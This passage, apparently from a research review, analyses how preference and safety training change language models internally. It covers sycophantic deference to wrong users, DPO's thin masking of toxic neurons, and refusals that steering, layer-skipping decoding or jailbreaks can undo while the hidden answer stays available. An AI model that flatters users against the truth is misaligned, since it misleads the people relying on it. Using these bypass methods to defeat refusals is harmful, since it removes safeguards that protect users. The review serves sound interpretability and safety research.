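Dahiya and Blondin then copied the head's final weights into the early checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. In three models of different sizes, this recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. Ordinary next-token prediction had produced a late addition that suppresses an older tendency, as one might expect safety training to do, and this addition made the model more accurate. The head-level account covers only these three small models, although they also found related reversals in GPT-2 and OLMo.

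### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. It is a harder case because many researchers attribute it to preference training, and because "the model knows the truth but defers to the user" sounds much like a description of late suppression.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the user's choice was always wrong. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Claims of expertise changed the rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. To see where the agreement arose, the researchers applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and computed a "decision score" for each option $x$ at every layer:

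$$\mathrm{DS}(x) = \frac{s_x - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}},$$

where $s_x$ is the option's score under the lens, and $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the four options. (The formula here leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The top option gets 1 and the bottom one 0.

In Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in layers 1 to 10. Around layers 16 to 19 the runs diverged. Without an opinion in the prompt, the model came to prefer the correct answer, and with one it came to prefer the user's. Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge in deeper layers. Yet they also observe that, with the opinion present, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". If so, there is nothing for the late layers to override. The pattern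 looks more like bypass: the weights that produce the correct answer are intact, since the plain question triggers them, but the question with an opinion attached doesn't. (The decision score is a blunt instrument for settling this, because the top option gets the same score whether it leads by a hair or by a mile.)

Their patching experiment isn't good evidence for the override. Replacing the residual stream of the opinion run with that of the plain run cut Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap induced agreement. But Wang and colleagues made the swap at layer 32 of Llama, which has 32 layers, and at layer 27 of Qwen, which has 28. At that depth the residual stream is nearly the output, so copying it from another run mostly copies that run's answer and tells us very little about how the model produced it.

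Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found a similar pattern using the tuned lens on the same two models and Gemma-2-9B-IT. They subtracted the score of the user's answer from the score of the answer the model gives when nobody states an opinion. The difference was near zero through the early and middle layers. In later layers it rose steeply on neutral prompts, but on prompts with an opinion it favored the user's answer by the final layer. Neither the tuned lens nor the logit lens showed an early preference for the correct answer. The logit lens result matters because the tuned lens can hide an early preference that later layers reverse, a flaw the logit lens doesn't have.

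Feng and colleagues also let the models reason in writing before answering, and measured the same difference after each tenth of the reasoning. In some responses it favored the user's suggestion at the start and the model's own answer at the end, while in others it moved the opposite way. A lean toward the user before the reasoning began therefore did not settle the answer. The end points are less informative, because the researchers sorted the responses by outcome, which largely determines them. Among questions that Qwen had originally answered correctly, it switched to the user's suggestion 38% of the time when it answered directly and 8% of the time when it reasoned first. Five of the six models tested switched less often when they reasoned first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched more often.

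*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) predicted how strongly reasoning models favored a user's wrong answer, using either their hidden states or the text they had written. For a Llama model, predictions from hidden states were 15.2% better, which the study takes as a likely sign of "active suppression of correct-answer representations". For Falcon-H1R, predictions from the text were 8.7% better. The Llama result shows that the hidden states contain information the text doesn't, but that information could just as well be an early commitment to the user's answer as a suppressed correct answer.

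None of these lens studies examined a base model, so they can't show what preference training contributed. The behavior itself is clearly older. Wang and colleagues' seven models included OPT, Falcon and Pythia, which are plain pretrained models, and no model agreed with the user less than 46.6% of the time. (A weak model might agree simply because it copies the letter it has just read, much as the young Pythia models copied the repeated name.)

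Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on timing in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Sycophancy score (%) | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
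|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pushback | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Flatters users who ask for advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Most of the sycophancy does not seem to begin with preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On factual questions, the base models were the most sycophantic. However, base models are hard to test because they often produce malformed replies, which the researchers had to filter out. Preferences may also have entered through the fine-tuning data, much of which came from commercial models that had themselves undergone preference training. Preference training still plays some part, since in all three model families the preferred responses in the preference data scored higher on a sycophancy direction than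 the rejected ones.

### Attributing suppression to safety training

Surprisingly few studies compare aligned models with their base checkpoints, although this is the obvious way to test whether safety training caused the suppression. Zahraei and colleagues, who attribute the suppression of cultural knowledge to safety training, probed seven models and found the information encoded in early layers and inverted in late ones. All seven were aligned models, and the researchers concede that this analysis "constrains the shape of the trajectory but not its cause". A later section covers their other evidence about the cause. Research on sycophancy has a similar gap. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), earlier studies had not shown by intervention which individual components carry a user's stated opinion. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) notes that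 researchers still understand little about how the internal changes from post-training produce sycophancy.

A comparison of the base and safety-trained models has to use the same prompts and, as far as possible, the same lens. The effect of training is how much further the answer falls in the trained model than in the base model. If an answer's score drops by 3 between the middle layers and the output before safety training, and by 4 after it, then training accounts for a drop of 1. The answer also has to be ahead at some intermediate layer on the same prompts where the model withholds it. This requirement is a problem for the override account of sycophancy, and decoding the answer with a probe doesn't show that the answer was ahead.

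A clear difference between a chat model and its base model might not come from safety training. A released chat model has usually learned a conversational format, ordinary instruction following and a set of refusals, and any of these could change its late layers. Checkpoints saved between training stages help to separate these effects, as would a control model fine-tuned for equally long on harmless data.

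A causal test modeled on Dahiya and Blondin's transplant would be stronger still. If safety training put the suppression into particular late components, then copying those components into the base model should stop it from giving the answer, even though its middle layers still favor that answer. A failed transplant would be harder to interpret, because the late components might depend on signals that only the retrained earlier layers produce.

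## What preference training changes inside the model

Some of the most detailed comparisons of a model before and after preference training concern toxic language. In one, Lee and colleagues studied GPT2-medium and found that training bypassed the unwanted computations, though later work has considerably revised their explanation. The dispute depends on what DPO optimizes and how an MLP block promotes a word.

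### The DPO loss

For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_+$ and a dispreferred response $y_-$, the DPO loss compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

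The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much a given departure from the copy affects the loss. At the start both ratios are 1, so each pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, making the dispreferred response 100 times less likely lowers the loss to 0.49. Making the preferred response 100 times more likely has the same effect, and so does making the preferred response ten times more likely and the dispreferred response ten times less likely.

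Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two log ratios. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which approaches zero as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches it, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox*. DPO therefore keeps pushing $\Delta$ up even after the model clearly prefers the right response.

For a single next token, the push has a simple geometry, which *MetaSteer* (2026) sets out. If $h$ is the final hidden state and $u_+$ and $u_-$ are the unembedding rows of the two tokens, then

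$$\log \pi(y_+\mid x) - \log \pi(y_-\mid x) = h \cdot (u_+ - u_-).$$

To favor one token over the other, training has to move $h$ along the fixed direction $u_+ - u_-$. For longer responses, this holds exactly only at the first token where the two responses differ. The formula doesn't specify which layers should produce the movement, so it is compatible with both late suppression and bypass.

### Key vectors and value vectors

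An MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, both as long as the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x).$$

The product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how well the residual stream matches the neuron's key. In GPT-2, $g$ is the GeLU function, which leaves large positive matches almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. The result $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, which determines how much of the value vector the block adds to the residual stream. Each block of GPT2-medium has 4,096 neurons. Newer models such as Llama compute the activation in a more complicated way, but their MLP blocks also add up value vectors.

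Multiplying a neuron's value vector by the unembedding matrix shows which words the neuron promotes. Suppose a neuron raises a curse word's score by 1.5 for each unit of activation. If the residual stream matches the neuron's key with a strength of 2, the activation is 1.95 and the score rises by 2.9. If earlier layers have shifted the residual stream so that the match is −0.5, the activation is −0.15 and the score falls by 0.2. The neuron's weights are the same in both cases, so inspecting them alone would reveal no difference.

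### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

To find the neurons that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labeled for toxicity. The probe used the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all positions, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a direction in the same space as the value vectors, so they could look for neurons whose value vectors point the same way. Some of these neurons promoted curse words, and others promoted insults such as "idiots" and "hypocritical". These directions influence the model's output. Subtracting one such neuron's value vector from the final residual stream reduced the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction reduced it to 0.245.

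The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations normally, and wrote the dispreferred ones while a steering method pushed it toward text that the probe would classify as toxic. The probe's direction is therefore probably more prominent in the results than it would be with human-written examples. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

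The weights hardly changed. Every parameter vector, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training, and the average norm difference was below 0.00001. The cosine similarity alone would be weak evidence, because two equally long vectors with a similarity of 0.99 can still differ by 14% of their length.

Even so, the toxic neurons' average activations dropped, because the residual stream reaching them had shifted. Lee and colleagues examined layer 19, which has one of the most toxic neurons. Across prompts, DPO had shifted the residual stream there in a consistent direction, away from the region that activates this neuron. They call this shift a learned offset.

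The offset comes from many small changes in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors in those layers moved in the direction opposite to the offset. But most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and GeLU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation, which reverses the sign of its contribution. A change of −0.01 in a value vector, multiplied by an activation of −0.1, adds 0.001 in the direction of the offset. Thousands of such contributions can move the residual stream noticeably while each weight barely changes.

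The logit lens results also favor bypass over late suppression. Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts on which the original model's next token was a particular curse word. Several MLP blocks sharply raised the word's probability before DPO but raised it far less afterward. If DPO worked by late suppression, these blocks would have promoted the word as much as before. A stronger competing token could also lower the lens probability, but that is unlikely to explain the whole change because the toxic neurons' activations fell too. The bypass was incomplete, since in three example prompts the curse word was no longer the most likely token but stayed among the top five.

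In a final test, the researchers reactivated the toxic neurons of the DPO-trained model. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above the original model's 0.453, and perplexity stayed the same. This rules out erasure, because the model could still produce toxic text without relearning how. The result doesn't establish that DPO worked mainly by reducing those neurons' activity, because strongly activating them might overwhelm DPO's other changes.

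Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small because the training objective penalizes departures from the starting model. They contrast their result with fine-tuning on synthetic tasks, which typically has no such penalty and produced "wrappers" in late layers. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare DPO with a version that lacks the penalty, and a short training run might leave the weights nearly unchanged even without it.

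### The toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation that DPO mainly quiets toxic neurons, using GPT2-medium and three larger models. They applied DPO to each model with the same 24,576 pairs. Then, in the pretrained version of each model, they set the toxic neurons' activations to their average values after DPO. If the explanation is right, this patch should reproduce most of the drop in toxicity.

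| Toxicity score | GPT2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Pretrained, 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Pretrained, all four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

(The GPT-2 scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues partly because a different program rated the text.)

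Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT2-medium, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Patching only neurons whose top words were recognizably toxic reproduced 20% in GPT2-medium and less than 2% in the other three. The original account was based on GPT2-medium, which fits it better than the other models do.

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron adds along the probe's direction $W$, before and after DPO:

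$$\Delta_i = \big(m_i^{\mathrm{pre}} v_i^{\mathrm{pre}} - m_i^{\mathrm{DPO}} v_i^{\mathrm{DPO}}\big) \cdot \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}.$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron contributes less toxicity after training. Between 52% and 58% of neurons had a positive $\Delta_i$, and the rest contributed more toxicity than before. The reduction in toxicity is therefore the net effect of many small changes that partly cancel. In Llama, the typical neuron's activation shifted by less than 1%.

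Yang and colleagues divided the helpful neurons into four groups by whether the neuron's value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered activations in neurons that point toward toxicity and raised them in neurons that point away from it. In Llama, each group made up about a quarter of the helpful neurons. In GPT2-medium, 90% of the helpful neurons had negative activations, which fits the earlier finding that the offset came mostly from inactive neurons.

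Patching all four groups reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and it reduced toxicity more than DPO did in the other two models. This is partly expected, because the groups cover every combination of two yes-or-no properties. Together they contain every neuron that moved against toxicity, and the patch leaves out every neuron that moved toward it. The wide spread of the effect is more informative, since the four groups contain about 240,000 neurons in Llama.

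A better test used no information from the DPO-trained models. The researchers slightly shifted the activations of just over half the neurons in each pretrained model, choosing the direction of each shift from the neuron's value vector. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, although the text overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia continuations. Small shifts across many neurons are therefore enough to match DPO's effect on toxicity.

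All of this depends on measuring toxicity along a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT2-medium, many neurons pointed toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so it became unclear how to group them.

The original claim is still partly right. DPO hardly changed the weights of any of the four models, the toxic neurons in GPT-2 become less active, and reactivating them restores toxicity. Masking is still the right description of GPT-2, and Yang and colleagues describe harmful capabilities after DPO as "thinly masked". But making a few toxic neurons less active is a minor part of what DPO does. Much of the reduction in toxicity comes from neurons that now counteract it more strongly, which is closer to cancellation than to bypass.

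That also makes the lens plot harder to interpret. The logit lens shows the sum of everything written so far, so it can't distinguish a layer that no longer promotes a word from one that both promotes and cancels it. The plot does show that GPT-2 no longer builds up the curse word and then discards it at the end. The timing is less clear for the three larger models. The reduction was greatest in their later layers, but using a probe from the last layer may exaggerate the contribution of the layers near it.

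### Other preference data and methods

Detoxifying a pretrained model with artificial pairs is a much narrower task than training a chat model on general preferences. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference methods to three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used a linear probe to test how separable the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses were. DPO reduced separability in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, and a comparison of features before and after training suggests that it rotated many of those features. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, left separability about the same, while two other methods increased it.

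These experiments updated only attention weights, so the MLP key and value vectors did not change, yet the hidden states still changed substantially. Training can therefore considerably reorganize what a model represents without changing its MLP weights. But the measurements concern whether a response is preferred, not whether an unwanted answer is still available, and Sinha and colleagues did not intervene on the model to test whether the changes affect behavior.

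General preference data may also teach a model relatively little about safety. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on to meet the preference objective by turning a model's interpretable features up or down. The add-on relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting rather than features for concepts such as honesty. If ordinary preference training works similarly, many of the differences between a chat model and its base model have nothing to do with suppressed answers.

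### Layers that still oppose the preferred answer

The toxicity studies found neurons with opposing effects, and whole layers also oppose each other. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B questions along with a passage that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. They set the attention output of one layer at a time to zero and measured how this changed the lead of the passage's answer, the target, over the competing answer. A layer supports the target if zeroing its attention output shrinks the lead, and opposes the target if the lead grows.

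Before DPO, 283 of 300 questions had at least one layer that supported the target by more than 0.5 score units and another that opposed it by as much. This happened even when the model answered as the passage required. In one example, a passage names Kering as the owner of Arsenal football club, and the model duly answered "Kering". One layer supported that answer by 1.8 units, while another opposed it by 6.8. (The effects come from separate interventions, so they don't add up to the final lead.)

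DPO changed a layer's effect on a given question by 1.00 unit on average. The mean effect changed sign in 8 of the 32 layers, but 11 layers still opposed the target on average after training. The 95% confidence interval was entirely below zero for eight of these, compared with four layers before DPO. Training for the target answer therefore did not require the opposition to disappear. Zhang and colleagues again found opposing effects with a different model and a summarization task, on all 300 inputs before and after DPO.

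This fits masking, since the preferred answer can score highest while parts of the network still lower its score. But a layer that lowers that score isn't necessarily promoting the old answer. It may contribute something general that happens to favor the competing answer, and zeroing a whole layer's attention is a crude intervention. The task also isn't safety training, and the answer that DPO teaches the model to avoid here is often the true one.

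### Whether information about truth survives

DPO might also damage a model's representations of facts. Huang and colleagues studied confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gives an average token probability of at least 0.95. In five model families, the instruction-tuned version made 10 to 35 times as many of these as its base model. Among checkpoints from one open project, Tülu 3, the base model made 63 confident errors on 22,267 questions, and the count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after a final round of reinforcement learning.

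The logit lens shows confidence growing near the output. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the top two tokens stayed close to zero through about the first 85% of the layers, then grew to more than 4 points. The same late increase appears when the answer is correct, and also in the base model on the few questions where it is equally confident. Post-training did not create this increase, but made it occur on many more wrong answers.

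Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on 2,000 confident correct answers and 2,000 confident errors to test whether the earlier layers still distinguish the two.

| Probe AUROC, Mistral-7B | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| After ten passes of DPO | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.804 |

The probe scores are nearly the same before and after DPO, even with ten passes over the preference data, a deliberately severe test. Factual accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 42.9% after the tenth, but whatever caused the additional errors did not remove the information the probes were using.

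A probe of this kind can detect errors even if the model isn't hiding the correct answer. It needs only some sign that an answer is likely to be wrong, and that sign could be the obscurity of the person or place in the question, since confident errors are more common on obscure subjects. When Mistral was confidently wrong about such subjects, the correct answer's first token had a median rank of 42 in the vocabulary. On better-known subjects the median rank was 6, so in some of those errors the model may have come close to giving the correct answer. Huang and colleagues conclude from the probes that the hidden states don't retain the correct name when the model gets it wrong.

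### Racial bias and a change in representation

The changes described so far mostly leave the model's earlier way of producing an answer in place. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a study of racial bias, suggests that alignment can also change how a model understands the question. The study compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on two kinds of prompt. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts gave the model the same words and asked it to pair them itself.

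Alignment reduced biased responses to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, where an unbiased model would pair the words at random and score 50%, bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. The aligned model's implicit bias depended heavily on how clearly the prompt referred to race. It was 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", and 93.6% when the prompt presented the words as colors, almost the same as with no clarification.

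Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model interprets the ambiguous words as colors, so the words don't activate what it has learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. (They count the pairings as biased because a reader could take them as racial, though some may reflect associations with the color black.) To test this, they patched the hidden states of "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question asking whether a word refers to race or color. Their score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over layers. A positive score means that the hidden state represents the word more as a color than as a race.

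| Color-minus-race score, implicit prompts | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" without clarification | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same words presented as colors | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names that indicate race | −0.345 | −0.038 |

This is good evidence about the aligned model, whose hidden states for the ambiguous words resemble its hidden states for colors and are quite unlike those for names. The evidence about the base model is weaker. Sun and colleagues interpret its near-zero scores as awareness of both meanings, but it scored about the same when the prompt said that the words were colors and when it used names that plainly indicate race. The measurement seems barely able to detect the difference in the base model, so it can't show that alignment weakened an existing representation of race. A second method, in which the model describes its own hidden states in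 words, supports their account better, because the aligned model gave 74.4% fewer descriptions related to race than the base model.

The claim that the change happens in early layers depends mainly on interventions. Replacing the hidden states of "black" and "white" with ones from an unambiguously racial context lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model to treat the words as racial terms lowered bias to 42.3% when it changed only the early layers, and to 58.7% when it changed only the late ones. These experiments support the claim that recognizing race reduces the bias, but they are weaker evidence of where alignment changed the model. By the later layers, attention heads have probably already carried the meaning of "black" to the position where the answer forms, so correcting the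 word's own hidden state there would have little effect, wherever alignment made its change.

Sun and colleagues also did this internal analysis on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The aligned version of that model still gave biased responses to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it lacks half of the pattern they set out to explain in the larger model. Both comparisons include every difference between a base model and its aligned release, so neither can isolate the effect of preference training.

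If this explanation is right, alignment changed the model's representation as well as its choice of output. Ambiguous words would no longer trigger the concept of race, although the aligned model still represents race clearly when it sees a name. This would be a kind of bypass rather than erasure, and the model needs the bypassed concept to avoid the stereotype.

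## Answers still present when a model refuses

Researchers can compare a detoxified model's continuation of a sentence with the one it wrote before detoxification, but a refusal contains no answer to compare. The model may have formed an answer at some layer that was then overridden by the refusal, or it may never have begun to compute one.

### Harmful requests and early decoding

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether answers are still present when a model refuses. The researchers gave the chat version of Llama 2 13B 100 harmful requests, reworded to make the harm less obvious. (The rewording made about a tenth of such requests harmless.) The normal model responded to 39% of them. The researchers then used early decoding, which skips the layers after a chosen one. Decoding from the best single layer raised the response rate only to 40%, but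 the rate reached 55% when a request counted as answered if any of about a dozen middle and late layers produced a response. An automated rater judged the responses, and the people who checked a sample of its judgments agreed with one another only moderately (0.415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The researchers conclude that harmful content remains in the early layers while safeguards act in later ones. But they describe skipping layers only for the first generated token, which implies that the full model generated the rest. A refusal usually depends heavily on its opening words. If skipping layers replaces "Sorry" with another word, the model may then write a harmful answer that didn't exist at any layer when the first token was generated. A useful control would have replaced the first token with a random word.

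The researchers also infer from the rise to 55% that refusing different requests depends on different layers. That may be true, but a dozen attempts will usually succeed more often than one, so the fair comparison is with a dozen ordinary attempts. The automated rater also counted mere willingness to answer as success, though a willing answer may reveal nothing harmful.

The study suggests that the model could still write harmful text without retraining, which would mean that safety training had masked the ability rather than erased it. But the study can't show that the text was already present in the early layers.

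### Survey answers beneath a refusal

Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this difficulty, because a single token can express the whole answer. In a much larger study of refusals, Zahraei and colleagues gave 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys, with a total of 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. In a typical prompt, the model has to answer as a Jordanian would and rate, from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), the statement that university is more important for a boy than for a girl. The researchers classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of these, compared with 12.4% of the harmless questions.

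They scored an answer $\hat{y}$ by its distance from the country's average human answer $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - \bar{y}|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}.$$

When a model refused, the researchers took the final layer's probabilities for the valid options at the refusal's first token, rescaled them to sum to 1, and used the average of the options, weighted by these probabilities, as $\hat{y}$. In an invented example, the word that opens the refusal has a probability of 98%, and options 1 to 4 have 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.7% and 1.0%. Rescaling gives the options 5%, 10%, 35% and 50%, so their weighted average is 3.3. If the human average is 3.0, the score is 0.90.

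On the sensitive questions, the distributions behind refusals scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. In 19 of 23 models with alignment training, the distributions behind refusals were closer to the human data than the freely given answers were. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that the model has formed a reasonably accurate answer and a safety-trained gate blocks it.

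The main comparison slightly favors refusals, because it compares an average over options with single answers. In the invented example, a model that gave its most likely option, 4, would score only 0.67. But the researchers also compared averages with averages, question by question, and the refused distributions still scored 0.025 better on the sensitive questions. On moderately sensitive questions, they were slightly worse.

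Mislabeled refusals don't explain the gap either. Human annotators checked 500 responses that an automated judge had labeled as refusals and found that 27% contained an answer, often after a long disclaimer. Excluding responses that were probably mislabeled increased the gap to 0.030.

The changes across training stages also fit the idea of a gate. The table shows one family of models, OLMo-32B, on the sensitive questions.

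| OLMo-32B checkpoint | Questions refused | Score on questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

After supervised fine-tuning, refusals nearly quadrupled while accuracy did not fall. The base model's 20.5% is probably mostly failures to produce a usable answer, since nobody had trained it to refuse. In the smaller OLMo-7B, accuracy also improved on the questions that all four checkpoints answered, so the improvement there does not come only from refusing hard questions. Still, accuracy on answered questions is only indirect evidence about the refused ones.

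### What the survey measure can establish

The measure uses the last layer, where probability is divided between the options and the refusal. In the earlier worked example, a refusal could become the most likely output because its own score rose, with no layer lowering the answer's score. The survey result is consistent with that case. The model still ranks the options sensibly when it refuses, which is evidence of masking, but the result doesn't show that the model scored one option highly at a middle layer and lowered that score later.

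The gap is also small and fragile. It disappeared when the researchers used a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, chosen by rating models that weren't told which questions had been refused. A measure of the whole distribution still favored the refusals there, but by less than half as much. In one model, reversing the numbering of the options raised the score by an average of 0.070, more than twice the main gap. Refused and answered questions also differ, and even when the comparison holds the question fixed, the refusals and answers come from different countries and models.

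It's also unclear how much the hidden distributions reflect knowledge of a particular country. Zahraei and colleagues tested whether they put more weight on the majority view of the country in the prompt than on the majority views of other countries. In most models the difference was zero or slightly positive. Much of the hidden distribution may therefore reflect a sensible guess about the region, or about people in general.

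Their logit lens readings are weak evidence of where suppression happens. The researchers compared the average predicted answer on sensitive and moderate questions at each layer, and took the layer with the largest gap as the peak of suppression. This was layer 17 of 32 in the Tulu and Llama models, but layer 1 in OLMo. Layer 17 is about halfway through the network, and at layer 1 a model has hardly begun to process the question, so neither result fits suppression in the late layers. A difference in average answers between two sets of questions may also have nothing to do with suppression.

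Interventions give stronger evidence that the refusals are easy to disrupt. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average hidden states on refused and on answered prompts. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forward or backward along this direction moved its refusal rate on 20 questions between 0% and 100%. When the rate was 0%, the model gave the answer that its output scores had already favored. But removing the direction at one layer at a time reduced Llama's refusals by 95% to 100%, no more than removing random directions did. In a Tulu model, removing the direction at layer 17 eliminated every refusal, while removing random directions eliminated 88%. If almost any disturbance of this kind ends a refusal, the refusal is shallow, but the experiment is weak evidence that one specific mechanism controls it.

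The researchers also copied hidden states from a run about a country for which the Tulu model answered into a run about a country for which it refused. This turned 42 of 48 refusals into answers, while the reverse swap turned only 7 of 48 answers into refusals. The copied hidden states therefore influence whether the model refuses. But the resulting answer may belong to the country that supplied the hidden states, so it was not necessarily present when the model refused.

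The researchers point to DPO as the training stage that creates the gate. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at once, on the same family of Tulu models. One feature was active on 28.6% of the sensitive questions, under 0.4% of the moderate ones and none of the harmless ones. Turning off such a feature raised the lens's predicted answer on sensitive questions by an average of about 0.29 scale points across 30 separately trained autoencoders, though the effect was positive in only 16 of them. The effect was the same size in the DPO checkpoint, so the feature does not come from the final round of reinforcement learning. It could still come from supervised fine-tuning, because the researchers compared only the DPO and final checkpoints. They found no reliable equivalent in OLMo or Llama.

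Zahraei and colleagues accept that a gate may not be the full explanation. They think alignment mostly suppresses expression on these questions but also partly counteracts the underlying encoding.

### Suppressed answers and biased representations

The answer a model withholds when it refuses can also be bad. Zahraei and colleagues therefore distinguish suppression failures, where the model represents the human view well but declines to express it, from representation failures, where it answers readily but gets the view wrong. They classified 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as suppression failures and 9 as representation failures. On the other 9, models answered well and seldom refused.

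Less refusal training could help with a suppressed answer but would only expose a biased one, so the distinction between the two failures is useful. The way the researchers apply it is less convincing. They sort questions by how often models refuse and how accurate the models are when they answer, without using the hidden distribution. They describe homosexuality as a typical suppressed topic and gender equality as a typical case of bias. Yet models scored 0.58 on both when they answered. The topics differ in how often models refused them, 42% for homosexuality and 22% for gender equality.

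A test that changed the prompt's wording supports the distinction better. Asking the model how an average person from the country would answer, instead of asking it to be that person, lowered refusals on sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6%. If the new wording mainly releases answers that the model represents well, the answers still hidden by refusals should be worse, and they were. With the original wording, the answer distributions behind refusals were closer to the human data than the expressed answers were, but with the new wording they were farther from it than the expressed answers. This reversal occurred only on the sensitive questions.

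### Refused information in neutral text

If safety training leaves the information behind a refused answer in place, that information might be detectable even when nobody asks for the answer. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) gave chat models a neutral sentence that only named something, such as a country or an occupation. They trained linear probes on the hidden states to predict how the same model would answer a question it normally refuses, such as one about the country's average IQ. They obtained those answers with jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals.

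For the IQ question, the probes' predictions had correlations above 0.8 with the models' replies. For occupations, most correlations in Gemma-2-9B were around 0.7, and those in smaller models were considerably lower. Some probes trained on a base model and its unforced answers worked about as well on the chat version. This suggests that chat training left at least some of these representations in place.

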